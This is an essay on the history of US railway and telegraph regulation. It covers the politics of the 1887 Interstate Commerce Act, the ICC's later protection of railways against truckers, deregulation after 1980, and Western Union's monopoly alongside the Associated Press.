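By 1886 each chamber had its own bill. John Reagan of Texas led the campaign in the House and Shelby Cullom of Illinois in the Senate. The railways preferred Cullom's bill.

| Issue | Reagan's bill (House) | Cullom's bill (Senate) | The 1887 Act |
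|---|---|---|---|
| Rebates | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Pools | Banned | Not banned | Banned |
| Higher charges for shorter trips | Strict ban | Ban with exceptions | Ban with exceptions |
| Who enforces the rules | Courts | A commission | A commission, with the courts behind it |

Reagan conceded nearly every point except pooling. The final bill passed in January 1887 by 219 votes to 41 in the House and 36 to 12 in the Senate.

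Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), explained this result by how the interests were spread across Congress. They assumed that railways wanted high rates on all their traffic and therefore opposed both the ban on pools and the short-haul clause. Small-town and big-city shippers disliked pools but disagreed about the short-haul clause, which could lower rates for the towns and raise them for the cities. Small-town shippers were strong in the House and railways in the Senate. Because committees could block proposals they disliked and a bill needed a majority in both chambers, neither side could get a law without giving the other something.

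They tested these assumptions on the House's July 1886 vote between the two bills and on its final vote. For each representative they used measures of the local economy, such as railway capital, the return on it and the value of farmland. In July, representatives from states with more railway capital and higher returns were less likely to support Reagan's bill, and those from states with valuable farmland were more likely to. They concluded that the Act gave some benefits to railways and others to small-town shippers, so it was neither simply a cartel for the railways nor simply a cure for their abuses.

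Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, repeated the test and added two scores for each representative, based on his whole voting record, typically about nine hundred votes on every kind of subject. The scores correctly predicted how 92 per cent of representatives voted in July, compared with 81 per cent for the economic measures. Guessing that everyone voted with the majority would have been right 56 per cent of the time. On the final vote, neither method did much better than guessing.

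The main division was between the South and New England. Representatives from the former Confederate states backed Reagan's bill by 57 votes to 4, and it would have lost without them. Only 5 per cent of New England's votes went to the bill. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that southerners resented northern ownership of their railways. They also found that representatives from states with a lot of railway capital were less likely to support the final Act, which does not fit the bargaining theory that the Act was a compromise railways could accept.

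A voting record predicts a vote without explaining it, and a southerner's hostility to northern capital may itself have been an economic interest. The economic measures were also crude, since they covered whole states and could not show the effect when a seat changed parties, as many did in the 1880s. The votes therefore give only weak support to this account of the bargain. They give no more support to Kolko's account, because the most reliable supporters of the harsher bill came from the region least sympathetic to the railways' owners.

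### What share prices can show

Share prices can be used to measure the law's value to railways without relying on what managers said. If investors want a 6 per cent return, a share they expect to pay $6 a year indefinitely will sell for $100. A new law that will raise the payment to $6.60 should raise the price to $110. But if investors already thought the law had a 50 per cent chance of passing, the share would have been trading at $105, and the law's passage would add only $5. If they had thought the chance was 90 per cent, it would add $1.

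The choice of dates therefore matters a great deal. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, tracked railway share prices through the passage of the 1887 Act and later laws and court rulings. Prices rose significantly when the Act passed and fell when the courts stripped the Commission of much of its power in the 1890s. Prager took this as evidence that railways welcomed regulation because it helped them enforce cartel-like agreements.

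The fall in share prices in the 1890s is more surprising, because the railways themselves had fought those cases and won. Perhaps each railway gained by defying an order against itself, while the industry as a whole lost a body that could discipline rate-cutters. But the Supreme Court began to outlaw the railways' rate-fixing associations in 1897, and investors may have marked down the shares for that reason too.

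The share-price study by Gilligan and colleagues, described earlier, found that coal companies gained as well as railways. Prager's cartel explanation does not obviously account for gains among shippers such as these. Railways in regions with valuable farmland gained less, perhaps because farmers there had more influence over the state commissions, which still controlled local rates.

In their 1987 working paper, Gilligan and colleagues found gains in every group in the spring of 1887, when the Commission began to interpret the short-haul clause. In the final version, published in 1990, they reported that the Commission's early rulings took away some of the railways' gains, which counts against their own idea that the clause was an important source of those gains. They still held that several interests had shaped the Act.

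Investors may also have learned little from the first event in that study, the Supreme Court's ruling of October 1886. Poole and Rosenthal read the debates and concluded, as Kolko had, that Congress was going to pass some kind of bill anyway. If they are right, investors learned more about which law they would get than about whether there would be one. Railway shares could have risen because the Act looked more like Cullom's bill than Reagan's, even if the owners would have preferred no law.

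Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, applied the method to twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that it had surprisingly little power to detect their effects, because investors had usually anticipated the changes. A finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence, including the finding that railways in unstable cartels gained no more than others. A clear rise in share prices is better evidence that investors expected higher profits, but it does not show which clause caused the rise or who lobbied for that clause.

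### What the railways won and lost

The railways won the ban on rebates, which they had wanted in order to stop large shippers from playing one line against another. They also won a commission, which most of them preferred to Reagan's plan of leaving enforcement to the courts. Published tariffs helped them too. Some railways may have profited from the short-haul clause, but the industry's long court fight against it suggests that many managers saw it as a loss.

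The railways lost on pooling, which mattered most to Fink and his allies. Congress banned pools in 1887, and the final Elkins Act of 1903 did not legalize them, although the Senate had approved doing so. The Mises Institute book argues that the Act achieved the same thing as legal pooling by making jointly filed rates binding. But a binding rate did not allow competitors to divide their traffic or earnings. In 1906 Congress gave the Commission power over maximum rates and again did nothing about pools. Burt observes that Kolko never explained why the railways, if they were in control, "got the stick but not the carrot". Part of the answer may be that the Commission was also lobbying Congress for more power from 1897 to 1906.

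Kolko's thesis is therefore much stronger for 1903 than for 1887. In 1887 the railways had a real influence on a law that other people had started, and they supported it partly to avoid a worse one. A company that expects regulation has good reason to endorse the mildest bill on offer, so its endorsement does not prove that it wanted to be regulated. The Pennsylvania Railroad's lawyer wrote the bill that became the Elkins Act of 1903, and the act gave the railways most of what they asked for. But the railway's interests overlapped with those of its smaller customers. Pennsylvania's independent oil producers had been petitioning Congress since 1876 to ban rebates.

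## Did railway regulation come to protect incumbents?

Railway regulation did come to protect established companies from cheaper rivals, but the railways were not always the companies that gained. In 1911 the Interstate Commerce Commission stopped American railways from raising their rates. Congress later gave it power to set minimum rates and to decide who could enter the business, and by 1940 it was also stopping truckers from lowering their rates. By the late 1970s, bankrupt railways ran more than a fifth of the country's track.

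### From capping rates to supporting them

After 1911 the Commission kept refusing most of the railways' requests. According to *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952), freight rates roughly tracked wholesale prices from 1908 to 1915. Prices then rose steeply in 1916, but the railways got no substantial rate increase until March 1918. By then the federal government was running them as a wartime measure.

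The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railways to private control and changed the Commission's job. Congress now wanted to keep weak railways alive as well as to stop strong ones from overcharging. It told the Commission to set rates that would earn the industry as a whole a fair return on the value of its property. It also added four powers:

- Minimum rates: the Commission could stop a railway from cutting a rate too far.
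- Entry and exit: a railway needed permission to build a new line or abandon an old one.
- Pooling: railways could form pools again if the Commission approved.
- Mergers: the Commission had to draw up a plan for combining the railways into a limited number of systems.

Minimum rates and entry controls could prevent ruinous rate wars, but they could also block a rival that charged less because it had found a cheaper way to operate.

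Trucks began taking freight from the railways in the 1920s, on roads that governments had paid for. In 1932 the Commission acknowledged that almost nobody was asking it to protect shippers from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came chiefly from the railways, which wanted it to set "minimum rather than maximum charges". The Commission endorsed regulating trucking that year. Railway representatives helped draft the legislation, while most truckers, all the main farm organisations and most groups of industrial shippers opposed it. The truckers' national association approved it late, after the Commission promised to put trucking under a separate bureau.

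The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 required interstate truckers to hold a licence and allowed the Commission to set their minimum rates. It exempted trucks that carried farm products, and left businesses free to carry their own goods. In 1940 Congress extended the Commission's control to barges and coastal shipping. Again, the railways supported the change and the farm organisations opposed it.

The last addition concerned rate bureaus, in which competing companies met to agree on prices. The western railways had run an elaborate agreement for settling rate disputes since 1932. Members of the Commission knew it existed but never made the railways file it. The Justice Department found out in 1943 and asked for a copy, and the railways cancelled the agreement within two weeks. The department sued them under the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to fix prices. The Commission then lobbied Congress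 for an exemption. In 1948 Congress overrode the president's veto to pass the Reed-Bulwinkle Act, which let the Commission exempt rate bureaus from those laws.

### How a cheaper trucker lost the freight

Between 1937 and 1940 the Commission set minimum rates for truckers across the Northeast and Midwest. Truckers had initially asked for these minimums. But in a 1940 dissent, Commissioner Joseph Eastman objected that a trucker who wanted to charge less now faced a much harder procedure than a railway did. The Commission turned down the truckers' petitions to change this.

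Some invented figures show how the rules worked together. Suppose a truck owner in the Northeast can carry machine parts at a full cost of $6.50 a ton. A railway spends $5 a ton moving the same parts and another $4 on its track and buildings, so its full cost is $9. The minimum rate for trucks is $8.

1. The truck owner needs a licence. Companies that were already operating on a date fixed in the Act had a right to one, but the Commission read this clause narrowly and refused many of them. A newcomer had to show that the public needed the service.
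2. The licence may not cover the job. The Commission often limited a trucker to certain goods, places or classes of customer.
3. If the licence does cover it, the owner must charge $8, although $6.50 would cover all the costs. For three years the Commission also made truckers prove that a competitive rate cut was justified, without asking the same of railways.
4. The railway offers $7. The Commission let railways justify a competitive rate by its added cost alone, here $5, while it expected a trucker's rate to cover the full cost.

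The shipper pays $7 to a railway whose full cost is $9, and the $6.50 truck gets no freight. The Commission's $8 minimum alone would still have let new truckers win freight with faster service, and licensing alone would have let licensed truckers undercut the railway.

The Commission's power over minimum rates could also hurt a railway. In the early 1960s the Southern Railway wanted to cut its grain rates by 60 per cent because it had developed a much more efficient grain car. *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures* (Wilson 2019) recounts that the Commission would allow a cut of only 53.5 per cent, to protect the barges. The Supreme Court sided with the railway, but the dispute took four years.

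In 1965 the Commission stopped two other railways from matching the rate that barges and trucks charged on a route from Pittsburgh to Kentucky. It had found that the railways' rate would not cover their costs and a fair profit, and this time the Supreme Court upheld the order. Wilson, who was arguing against similar rules for technology companies while a member of the Federal Trade Commission, treats both decisions as plain mistakes. The Kentucky case is harder to judge, because if a rate that low drives cheaper barges out of business, shippers may pay more later.

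### Captured or starved?

Huntington, a political scientist, argued that the Commission favoured the railways because an agency needs political support to protect its budget and powers. Farmers and shippers had provided that support until the First World War, but they lost interest once the worst discrimination had stopped. The Commission then turned to the railways for support and gave them favourable decisions in return. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, had predicted in the 1890s that the Commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

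The railways valued the Commission. In 1950 the president proposed to give the chairmen of several agencies more power and to appoint them himself. Railway witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the Commission by 66 votes to 13, but let nearly identical plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission go ahead.

Huntington's figures on rates are less persuasive. With 1913 levels set at 100, freight rates stood at about 165 in the late 1920s, while wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140. By 1932 wholesale prices had dropped by at least another 30 per cent, but freight rates never fell more than 11 per cent below their 1929 level. Huntington called this gap the price of railway support. But fixed costs raise a railway's average cost per ton in a slump, so even an impartial regulator might have allowed some of the gap. By 1950 the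 gap had closed, with both indices at about 230.

The trucking decisions are better evidence because in them the Commission applied different tests to two kinds of company that wanted the same freight. Even Huntington's critics may have accepted much of this. In *The ICC Re-Examined*, Huntington noted that one critic had in effect disputed only his proposal to move the Commission's regulatory work into the Department of Commerce.

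The economist George Stigler turned such cases into a general theory. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he noted that a government's power to forbid, compel, tax and subsidise is worth pursuing for any industry, and argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

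Small groups can win fights over regulation because each member has more at stake. Suppose a minimum rate brings 100 companies together an extra $50 million a year and costs 50 million households $1 each. Each company gains $500,000, enough to pay for a lobbyist, but no household will lobby against the rate to save $1.

This fits the railways' campaign against the truckers fairly well, but it leaves open which industry will acquire the regulation. Railways, truckers and barge owners were all organised but wanted different things. Most truckers opposed the 1935 Act. Das and Shughart nonetheless found in *Regulation And Economic Interests* that the evidence from trucking supports the capture theory, although legislators gave the industry less than it wanted because helping it lost them political support. Perhaps truckers came to value licensing once they had licences and newcomers did not.

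Stigler's theory also has trouble explaining the origins of the 1887 Act, since independent oil producers began the campaign for it. A 2021 assessment on the website ProMarket holds that the theory's analysis of how organised interests influence regulation has endured, as has its claim that the industry's interest weighs heavily once a regulator puts the rules into practice. This is narrower than Stigler's original claim and fits the Commission better, because shippers helped create the agency but the railways followed its work more closely and for longer.

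The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the Commission harmed railways by listening too closely to shippers. It held rates too low in the years before 1917, he argued, which left railways short of money for track and equipment and started their long decline.

Martin and Huntington can both be right, since they describe different decades. The railways were squeezed by 1916 and 1917. Whether they were squeezed earlier is less clear, because rates had kept up with wholesale prices, though the railways' own costs may have risen faster. The Commission's refusals to allow rate increases are also hard to blame for the bankruptcies of the 1970s, more than fifty years later. By then trucks had taken much of the railways' most valuable freight, and the Commission had spent decades trying to prop up the railways' rates.

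### What happened after 1980

In the mid to late 1970s American railways earned a return of about 2.5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for manufacturers. Trains were under orders to run slowly on nearly a sixth of the network, often because the track was in disrepair. When two railways proposed in 1963 to buy a struggling line, the Commission took ten years to respond, and then offered only a nonbinding plan. Free-market economists wanted to deregulate transport, and so did the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who argued that regulation was entrenching monopoly.

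Congress loosened the rules for railways in 1976 and went much further in 1980 with the Staggers Rail Act. The Act let a railway sign a confidential contract with a single shipper, and the Commission had no power over the contract's terms. The Act also made it easier to merge railways and abandon lines. Railways still had to provide service on reasonable request, except for traffic under contract. The Motor Carrier Act, also passed in 1980, made it easier to get a trucking licence and to change a rate. The Surface Transportation Board took over the Commission's remaining work in 1996.

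| | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Largest railways (Class I) | From 40 to 6 | 1980 to 2025 |
| Length of the rail network | From almost 165,000 miles to just over 91,000 | 1980 to 2022 |
| Rail rates after inflation | Up almost 30% | 2005 to 2022 |
| Accident rate at Norfolk Southern | Up 123% | Since 2013 |
| Accident rate at CSX | Up 72% | Since 2013 |
| Accident rate at Union Pacific | Up 52% | Since 2013 |

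The results in trucking were the clearest. A 1989 Federal Trade Commission study, which Wilson cites, found that rates in deregulated markets were about 40 per cent lower than on an equivalent route in Texas, where the state still regulated trucking. Because the routes were similar, the difference suggests that regulation had kept trucking rates well above what competition would have allowed.

Rail rates took longer to fall. Wesley Wilson (1994) found that deregulation at first raised rates for most kinds of goods, but that by 1988 it had lowered them for most and raised them for none. James MacDonald and Linda Cavalluzzo (1996) found that productivity grew sharply and that the railways' profits rose even as their rates fell. Shippers of grain, coal and other bulk goods got especially large discounts for filling whole trains.

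Buck argues that this success was too narrow. Deregulation rescued the railways' finances, but it gave up the Progressive Era's aims of stable service, equal treatment and development outside the big cities. Between 1981 and 1985 the Commission let railways abandon an average of 2,368 miles of track a year. By the mid-1990s more than 150 communities with over 10,000 people had lost their railway. Confidential contracts also brought back some of the old favouritism. Large retailers such as Walmart obtained better terms than small shippers, who could no longer see what their competitors paid.

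Buck also blames deregulation for the railways' recent failures. After the mergers, two railways in the East and two in the West controlled at least 80 per cent of their markets. Shippers had few alternatives when the railways began to run longer trains with fewer workers and less spare equipment. CSX cut its workforce by 16 per cent and its capital spending by 36 per cent between 2016 and 2018. In the summer of 2017 its trains became so congested that some factories nearly shut down while waiting for deliveries. Union Pacific closed a rail yard near Chicago in 2019. Two years later it suspended service from Los Angeles to Chicago for a week because it could not process the containers, then reopened the yard.

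These failures are evidence against the view that deregulation simply worked, which rests largely on studies of the 1980s and 1990s. They are weaker evidence in favor of the old system, because service was also poor in the 1970s, when much of the track was unfit for normal speeds. The rise in real rates begins in 2005, so it does not show that shippers now pay more than in 1980. The accident figures begin even later and do not cover the first three decades after the Staggers Act.

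Mergers probably explain more of the recent trouble than free pricing does. Congress could have let railways set their own rates while telling regulators to block more mergers. Interest in mergers also predated deregulation, since the 1920 Act required the Commission to plan for fewer and larger railways.

### Which rules kept rivals out

Entry control harmed newcomers most directly, because a trucker without a licence could not compete at any price. Minimum rates protected companies from licensed rivals, and antitrust immunity let established companies agree on prices. These rules were much more effective together. A rate bureau, for example, has little control over prices if outsiders can enter freely and charge less.

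It is less clear whether a nondiscrimination rule could have done the same. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an argument that common carriage itself helps companies collude by creating entry barriers, making products more alike, giving competitors advance notice of price changes and letting the government punish anyone who undercuts the agreed price. But most of these effects come from licences, published tariffs or minimum rates. A law can require equal treatment without those measures, although it is harder to enforce if customers cannot see one another's prices.

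The railways' own history gives a partial test. From 1887 to 1920 federal law required equal treatment and published tariffs, but it did not set minimum rates or require a railway to get the Commission's approval before building a line. Rates became steadier, yet a price war still wrecked the western railways' association in 1889. The rules may have softened competition, but they did not keep anyone out. The cost of laying track was enough to do that, so the period is limited evidence about businesses that are cheap to enter. Trucking was such a business, but the Commission never required equal treatment there without also imposing licences and minimum rates.

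Equal treatment can even help a newcomer. Suppose an established carrier moves 100,000 tons at $10 a ton, and a new rival offers $9 to a customer who ships 5,000 of those tons. If the established carrier can cut its price for that customer alone, matching the offer costs it $5,000. If it must charge all its customers the same price, matching the offer costs $100,000, so it will probably let the customer go. The disadvantage is that the other customers keep paying $10.

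The railways' conduct in the 1930s supports this reasoning. To win freight back from ships and barges, they asked the Commission to excuse them from the short-haul clause, so that they could cut rates where they faced that competition without cutting them elsewhere. They filed 136 such applications between 1930 and 1934. By April 1935, Huntington reports, the Commission had granted 88 and refused 19. The law barred a railway from raising a reduced rate merely because water competition had ended. In 35 of the cases the Commission got around this by granting the exception for a limited time, so that the old rate could return automatically when the exception expired if the competition had gone.

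## What did regulation do to the telegraph monopoly?

Railway regulation covered many companies and grew to include minimum rates and licences. The American telegraph, by contrast, had one dominant company, Western Union. No federal agency controlled what it charged the public until 1910, yet telegrams became much cheaper. Courts and legislatures secured fairer treatment for some customers, but the telephone did more than any law to end Western Union's dominance.

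### From 75 companies to one

In 1851 the census counted 75 telegraph companies in the United States. Four of them competed on the route between New York City and Buffalo, and rates there fell by more than half as new lines opened. The economic historian Tomas Nonnenmacher gives two reasons why so many companies merged over the next fifteen years.

One reason for telegraph companies to merge was efficiency. A message from Boston to St Louis could pass over the lines of five companies, and if it arrived garbled or not at all, none of them took responsibility. A company that owned the whole route had more reason to get the message right. It could also save money by running all its wires along one line of poles. The other was market power, because a company with fewer competitors could charge more.

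Patents sped up the mergers. In 1852 the Supreme Court ruled that a rival telegraph design infringed Samuel Morse's patent, and the companies using it merged with Morse companies. Regional monopolies had formed by 1857, and the six largest signed a pooling agreement. Western Union absorbed its last two large competitors in 1866. Blondheim's *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (2004) puts Western Union's share of the business at more than 90 per cent by that year.

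Regulation did not create the telegraph monopoly. Until 1866 Congress had done little for the industry except pay for Morse's first line and help companies build across public land to the Pacific.

### Who could buy the news

The New York Associated Press, founded in 1846, gathered news by telegraph and supplied it to newspapers. By 1867 it dominated a national coalition of regional press associations, usually called the Associated Press. Contemporaries described the Associated Press and Western Union together as "a double-headed monopoly".

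Western Union and the Associated Press protected each other. According to *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* (Kovarik, 2023), Western Union carried the Associated Press's news far more cheaply than any competitor's, and the Associated Press shielded Western Union from criticism in the newspapers. Part of the discount had a technical basis, because an operator in New York could send one report to more than a dozen towns at once, whereas a newspaper with its own correspondent had to pay for a message that only it would use. But a rival news agency could have sent its reports the same way, so this saving does not explain why rivals had to pay more.

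A newspaper could buy Associated Press news only if it was a member or had a contract, and existing members could keep out new newspapers. The journalist Will Irwin complained in 1911 that this closed the trade to young people, since nobody could start a newspaper without telegraphed news. Critics also accused the Associated Press and Western Union of secret rates and of contracts that forbade newspapers to disparage them. A newspaper with such a contract risked losing its main supply of national news if it attacked Western Union.

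Outsiders could not always tell who had been shut out. In the 1880s the Associated Press secretly agreed to give some regional news brokers exclusive reports in return for a kickback, according to Blevins's summary of *News Over the Wires*, Blondheim's 1994 book about the alliance. Few Americans had heard of the Associated Press, though most who were literate read its reports every day.

### The election of 1876

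Critics feared that the two companies could sway an election, and many believed they had done so in 1876. Early returns favoured Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, over Rutherford Hayes, the Republican. In the best-known version of the story, Western Union leaked a telegram to the *New York Times*, which also supported Hayes. The telegram showed that the Democrats were not yet sure they had won, and the newspaper told Republican leaders, who decided to fight on. History News Network's *Communications Companies Have Been Spying on You Since the 19th Century* repeats this version from Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch*.

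Lasar (2011) gives a different account, in which prominent Democrats asked the *Times* for the latest results and its managing editor, John Reid, realised from the question that they were worried. If so, nobody needed to leak anything. Reid alerted Republican officials, who sent telegrams saying that Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina were still undecided. Lasar thinks Western Union's Republican sympathies made it easy to send these telegrams, but a company that sold telegrams to the public would have carried them anyway.

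The leaked telegram is the weakest part of the case against the companies, although a leak was possible because Western Union kept a copy of every telegram and anyone with a friend in the company might see it. The charge that the Associated Press slanted its news has better support. Blondheim found that the AP's coverage was extremely biased towards Hayes while it cultivated a reputation for objectivity.

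Hayes won by a single electoral vote after months of dispute, so even a small influence could have mattered, though none of these accounts shows that the coverage changed the result in any state. Congress subpoenaed both parties' telegrams from Western Union during the dispute, so the government, as well as the company's allies, could get access to its files.

### The Post Roads Act of 1866

Congress passed its first general telegraph law in July 1866, the year Western Union completed its monopoly. The aim was to encourage new companies to compete with it, according to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Federal Regulation of the Media* (2024). An earlier bill would have given special privileges to one new company. Congress instead offered the same terms to every telegraph company. William Orton, the president of Western Union, set them out in Western Union's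 *A Letter to the Postmaster-General*, dated December 1873:

- A company could build lines along any military or post road, and across navigable rivers, in every state and territory.
- In return, the Postmaster General would set the rates for government messages each year, and those messages would go ahead of all others.
- After five years the government could buy any company's lines at a price set by five appraisers. The government and the company would each choose two, and those four would choose the fifth.

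The Act gave the government priority and a regulated price, but did not limit what a company could charge the public. Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* defends the Act against the charge that it was a feeble compromise. One senator called the proposals then before Congress an "entering wedge" against the monopoly, and Western Union, by accepting the Act, conceded that the government had an interest in how the company ran the telegraph.

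Western Union also used the Act to defend itself. It argued that the government's right to buy its lines was part of a bargain, which the government would break if it built a competing telegraph instead. A House committee agreed in 1869 and called the arrangement a "solemn compact". In a Nebraska lawsuit, the company argued that the state's courts had no authority over its rates because it had built its lines under the Act.

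The Act also did not reliably open the routes. The most valuable ones ran beside railways, and Western Union signed exclusive contracts with the railway companies. The first strong challenger after 1866 was Jay Gould, a financier who already had access to railway land. As late as 1935, a federal report found exclusive contracts with railways that Congress had helped to build, and called them "an open flouting of existing laws". The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1935), a trade newsletter, adds that Western Union had exclusive contracts with 1,316 hotels and 225 clubs.

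### The bills that failed

Reformers wanted the Post Office to run its own telegraph, either by buying Western Union or by competing with it. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2002) counts more than seventy such bills introduced between 1866 and 1890. Kovarik counts 96 bills and resolutions about Western Union and the Associated Press from 1870 to 1910, along with 48 committee reports. One early bill proposed a line from Washington to New York that would charge 15 cents for ten words. The average message then cost several times as much, though many messages went much farther.

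The two sides disagreed about what the telegraph was worth. John Creswell, the Postmaster General, estimated that the government could build a network as large as all the existing ones combined for $11.88 million. Orton replied that the companies' property had a market value of at least $50 million. If both were right, the government would have saved money by building its own lines, and Western Union's shareholders would have lost most of their investment.

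Nonnenmacher credits Western Union's lobby with blocking almost every bill. He judges that the few regulations that passed either helped the company keep its position or went unenforced. Walter Clark, a campaigner for public ownership, wrote in *Western Union's Power* in 1897 that the company lobbied by giving free telegraph service to influential officials and to every member of Congress who would take it. This resembled the railways' free passes, and nobody has shown how many votes it changed.

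Lobbying may not explain every defeat of the postal telegraph bills. In one session a Senate committee supported a bill after giving its opponents about fifteen minutes to speak, but the full Senate postponed it indefinitely. Some legislators doubted that the Post Office, which was losing money, could run a telegraph at a profit. An earlier Postmaster General had advised against the idea in 1866.

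Britain made the opposite choice and put its telegraphs under the Post Office in 1870. Britons sent about 5.8 million messages a year in the mid-1860s and 16.5 million in 1872, when they sent about as many per person as Americans. The lines cost far more than officials had expected. Officials spent over £800,000 from the Post Office's savings bank on the telegraph, and the Postmaster General resigned when this became public. These figures come from Orton, who was arguing against nationalisation and had reason to stress the losses. Even on his evidence, public ownership increased use quickly but left taxpayers with part of the cost.

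### Two newspapers in Lincoln, Nebraska

States passed their own telegraph laws. Nonnenmacher considers them largely futile because most of the business crossed state lines, but the courts allowed some state regulation. A Georgia law of 1887 required telegraph companies to accept messages and, once paid, to deliver them with due diligence or face a $100 penalty. In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. James* (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law even for messages from other states.

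Nebraska banned favouritism in the handling of messages and in rates for similar services. In April 1891 the publisher of the *Lincoln Daily Call* sued Western Union for charging it more than a competing newspaper, the *State Journal*, to receive Associated Press reports over its wires. In its complaint, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court decision *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Call Publishing Co.* (1901), the *Call* said it paid $5 a month for each 100 words it received daily, while the *Journal* paid $1.50. It also said it could not give up the reports without serious harm to its business.

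The evidence in the Nebraska Supreme Court's *W. Union Tel. Co. v. Call Pub. Co* (1895) was less one-sided.

| | *Lincoln Daily Call* | *State Journal* |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Afternoon | Morning |
| Most words it could receive each day | 1,500 | 5,600 |
| Monthly charge | $75 | $125 |
| Charge per 100 daily words, if it used them all | $5.00 | $2.23 |

The *Journal* bought more words than the *Call*, which needed its news between 11 in the morning and about 2.30 in the afternoon. The *Journal*'s contract covered only the night report, but in practice it received the day report too, because the telegraph office wrote that report out on copying paper and gave each newspaper a copy. The *Journal* also had an alternative to Western Union. It bought another agency's news over the wires of a smaller rival, the Postal Telegraph Company. The *Call* said that Western Union's contract with the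 Associated Press left it no other way to get its reports.

A jury awarded the *Call* $975. The Nebraska Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the two services differed and nobody had shown that the price gap was out of proportion to that difference. A second jury also found for the *Call*, and this time the court upheld the verdict.

Western Union then took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. It argued that only Congress could regulate messages between states, that Congress had made no rule about their price, and that no federal common law applied. Justice Brewer, who had written the Maximum Freight Rate opinion four years earlier, answered that this would leave customers with no legal protection from the company. The Court held that under the common law a carrier could not make "any difference in charge which is not based upon difference in service", and that even a justified difference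 in charge had to be reasonably proportionate to the difference in service.

The decision gave telegraph customers across the country a right to equal treatment without a new Act of Congress, but the right was expensive to enforce. The *Call* had to win two trials over ten years, and it could recover only the unreasonable part of what it had already paid.

The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 made it easier for customers to challenge rates by letting them complain to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could cap an unreasonable interstate rate as it already could for railways. The Act still let companies charge different rates for day, night, press and commercial messages, so customers could keep disputing whether two services were alike.

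### Why telegrams became cheaper

Between 1867 and 1900 Western Union's average charge fell from $1.09 to 30 cents a message, and its traffic rose from 5.8 million to 63.2 million messages a year. Nonnenmacher reports that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the company's revenue was still net profit.

If the company had kept 35 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit throughout, it would have spent about 71 cents on the average message in 1867 and kept 38 cents. In 1900 it would have spent about 20 cents and kept 10. Lower costs would then account for 51 cents of the 79-cent fall in price. The rest would be a smaller profit on each message, which the company could easily afford because it was sending eleven times as many messages.

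Falling costs best explain most of the decline, because the profit share stayed steady. Strong competition would have cut prices faster than costs and reduced that share. A monopoly also gains by passing on some of its savings, because lower prices attract more messages. Western Union saved money with duplex equipment, for example, which doubled a wire's capacity by sending messages in both directions at once. Most other American prices also fell between the late 1860s and the 1890s, so customers saved less in real terms than these figures suggest.

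Rivals nonetheless affected where and when prices fell. The rate for a telegram between Chicago and Milwaukee fell from 60 cents to 40 when a competing line opened in August 1867. It fell to 20 cents within three weeks of another line opening in November 1868. A year later, Western Union was carrying about a third more messages on the route but earning a fifth less, so it had little reason to cut rates first. One short route cannot represent the whole country, but Creswell and Orton both acknowledged the pattern. Creswell accused the company of cutting rates only to destroy its competitors. Orton said that it had made most of its cuts voluntarily, but that it had never been the first to cut rates on competing routes.

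The competition rarely lasted. Gould built up the Atlantic and Pacific Telegraph Company from 1874, and Western Union bought it in 1877. He started another company in 1879 and controlled Western Union by early 1881. The Postal Telegraph Company, founded in the 1880s, survived longer and at times carried 10 to 20 per cent of the traffic, but it never threatened Western Union's lead.

The law explains little of the fall in price. According to Orton, rates had already halved by 1873, before the Georgia law, the *Call* case or federal rate regulation. The Post Roads Act may have helped some early rivals build lines, and the threat of a government telegraph may have made Western Union more cautious about its charges, but nobody has measured either effect. The equal-treatment rules were more clearly useful in disputes like the one in Lincoln, where a customer paid more than its competitor.

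### Could a newspaper demand the news?

A right to fair telegraph rates did little to help a newspaper that could not buy news to send by telegraph. In 1900 the Illinois Supreme Court considered whether the Associated Press itself had to serve everyone.

The Associated Press became an Illinois corporation in 1892. A year later it contracted to supply the *Inter Ocean*, a Chicago newspaper, for ninety-two years at $102 a week. It promised not to supply any new newspaper in the area without the *Inter Ocean*'s written consent. In return, the *Inter Ocean* could not buy news from any agency that the Associated Press declared "antagonistic". Members that broke this rule faced a fine of up to $1,000 or suspension from the service.

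The *Inter Ocean* bought news from one of these agencies anyway. Two other Chicago newspaper companies complained, and the *Inter Ocean* went to court before the Associated Press could cut it off. In *Inter-Ocean Publishing Co. v. Associated Press* (1900), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the ban on buying from rivals because it tended to create a monopoly. The court also held that any publisher who wanted the news was entitled to buy it "without discrimination".

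The judges gave two reasons. The Associated Press's charter let it build telegraph lines and take land for them, and newspapers had become so dependent on its reports that few could survive without them. The first reason is close to the theory that carriers owe service in return for government grants, but Ray ties that duty to the use of a grant, and the Associated Press had never built lines or taken land. The second reason rests on dependence alone and could apply to many more businesses.

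The Associated Press responded by reorganising in New York that same year. In 1918 the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a cooperative under the state's Membership Corporations Law. In this form it could claim to choose its own members, as a club does. Other states did not have to follow Illinois, and in 1901 the Missouri Supreme Court refused the St. Louis *Star*'s request to make the Associated Press supply the paper.

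Two new agencies, United Press in 1907 and the International News Service in 1909, gave newspapers excluded from the Associated Press another source of news. Kovarik reports that the Justice Department made Western Union carry the new agencies' news at equal rates. Here a nondiscrimination rule helped newcomers because it stopped Western Union from favouring its old ally, the Associated Press. Neither agency seriously threatened the Associated Press, however.

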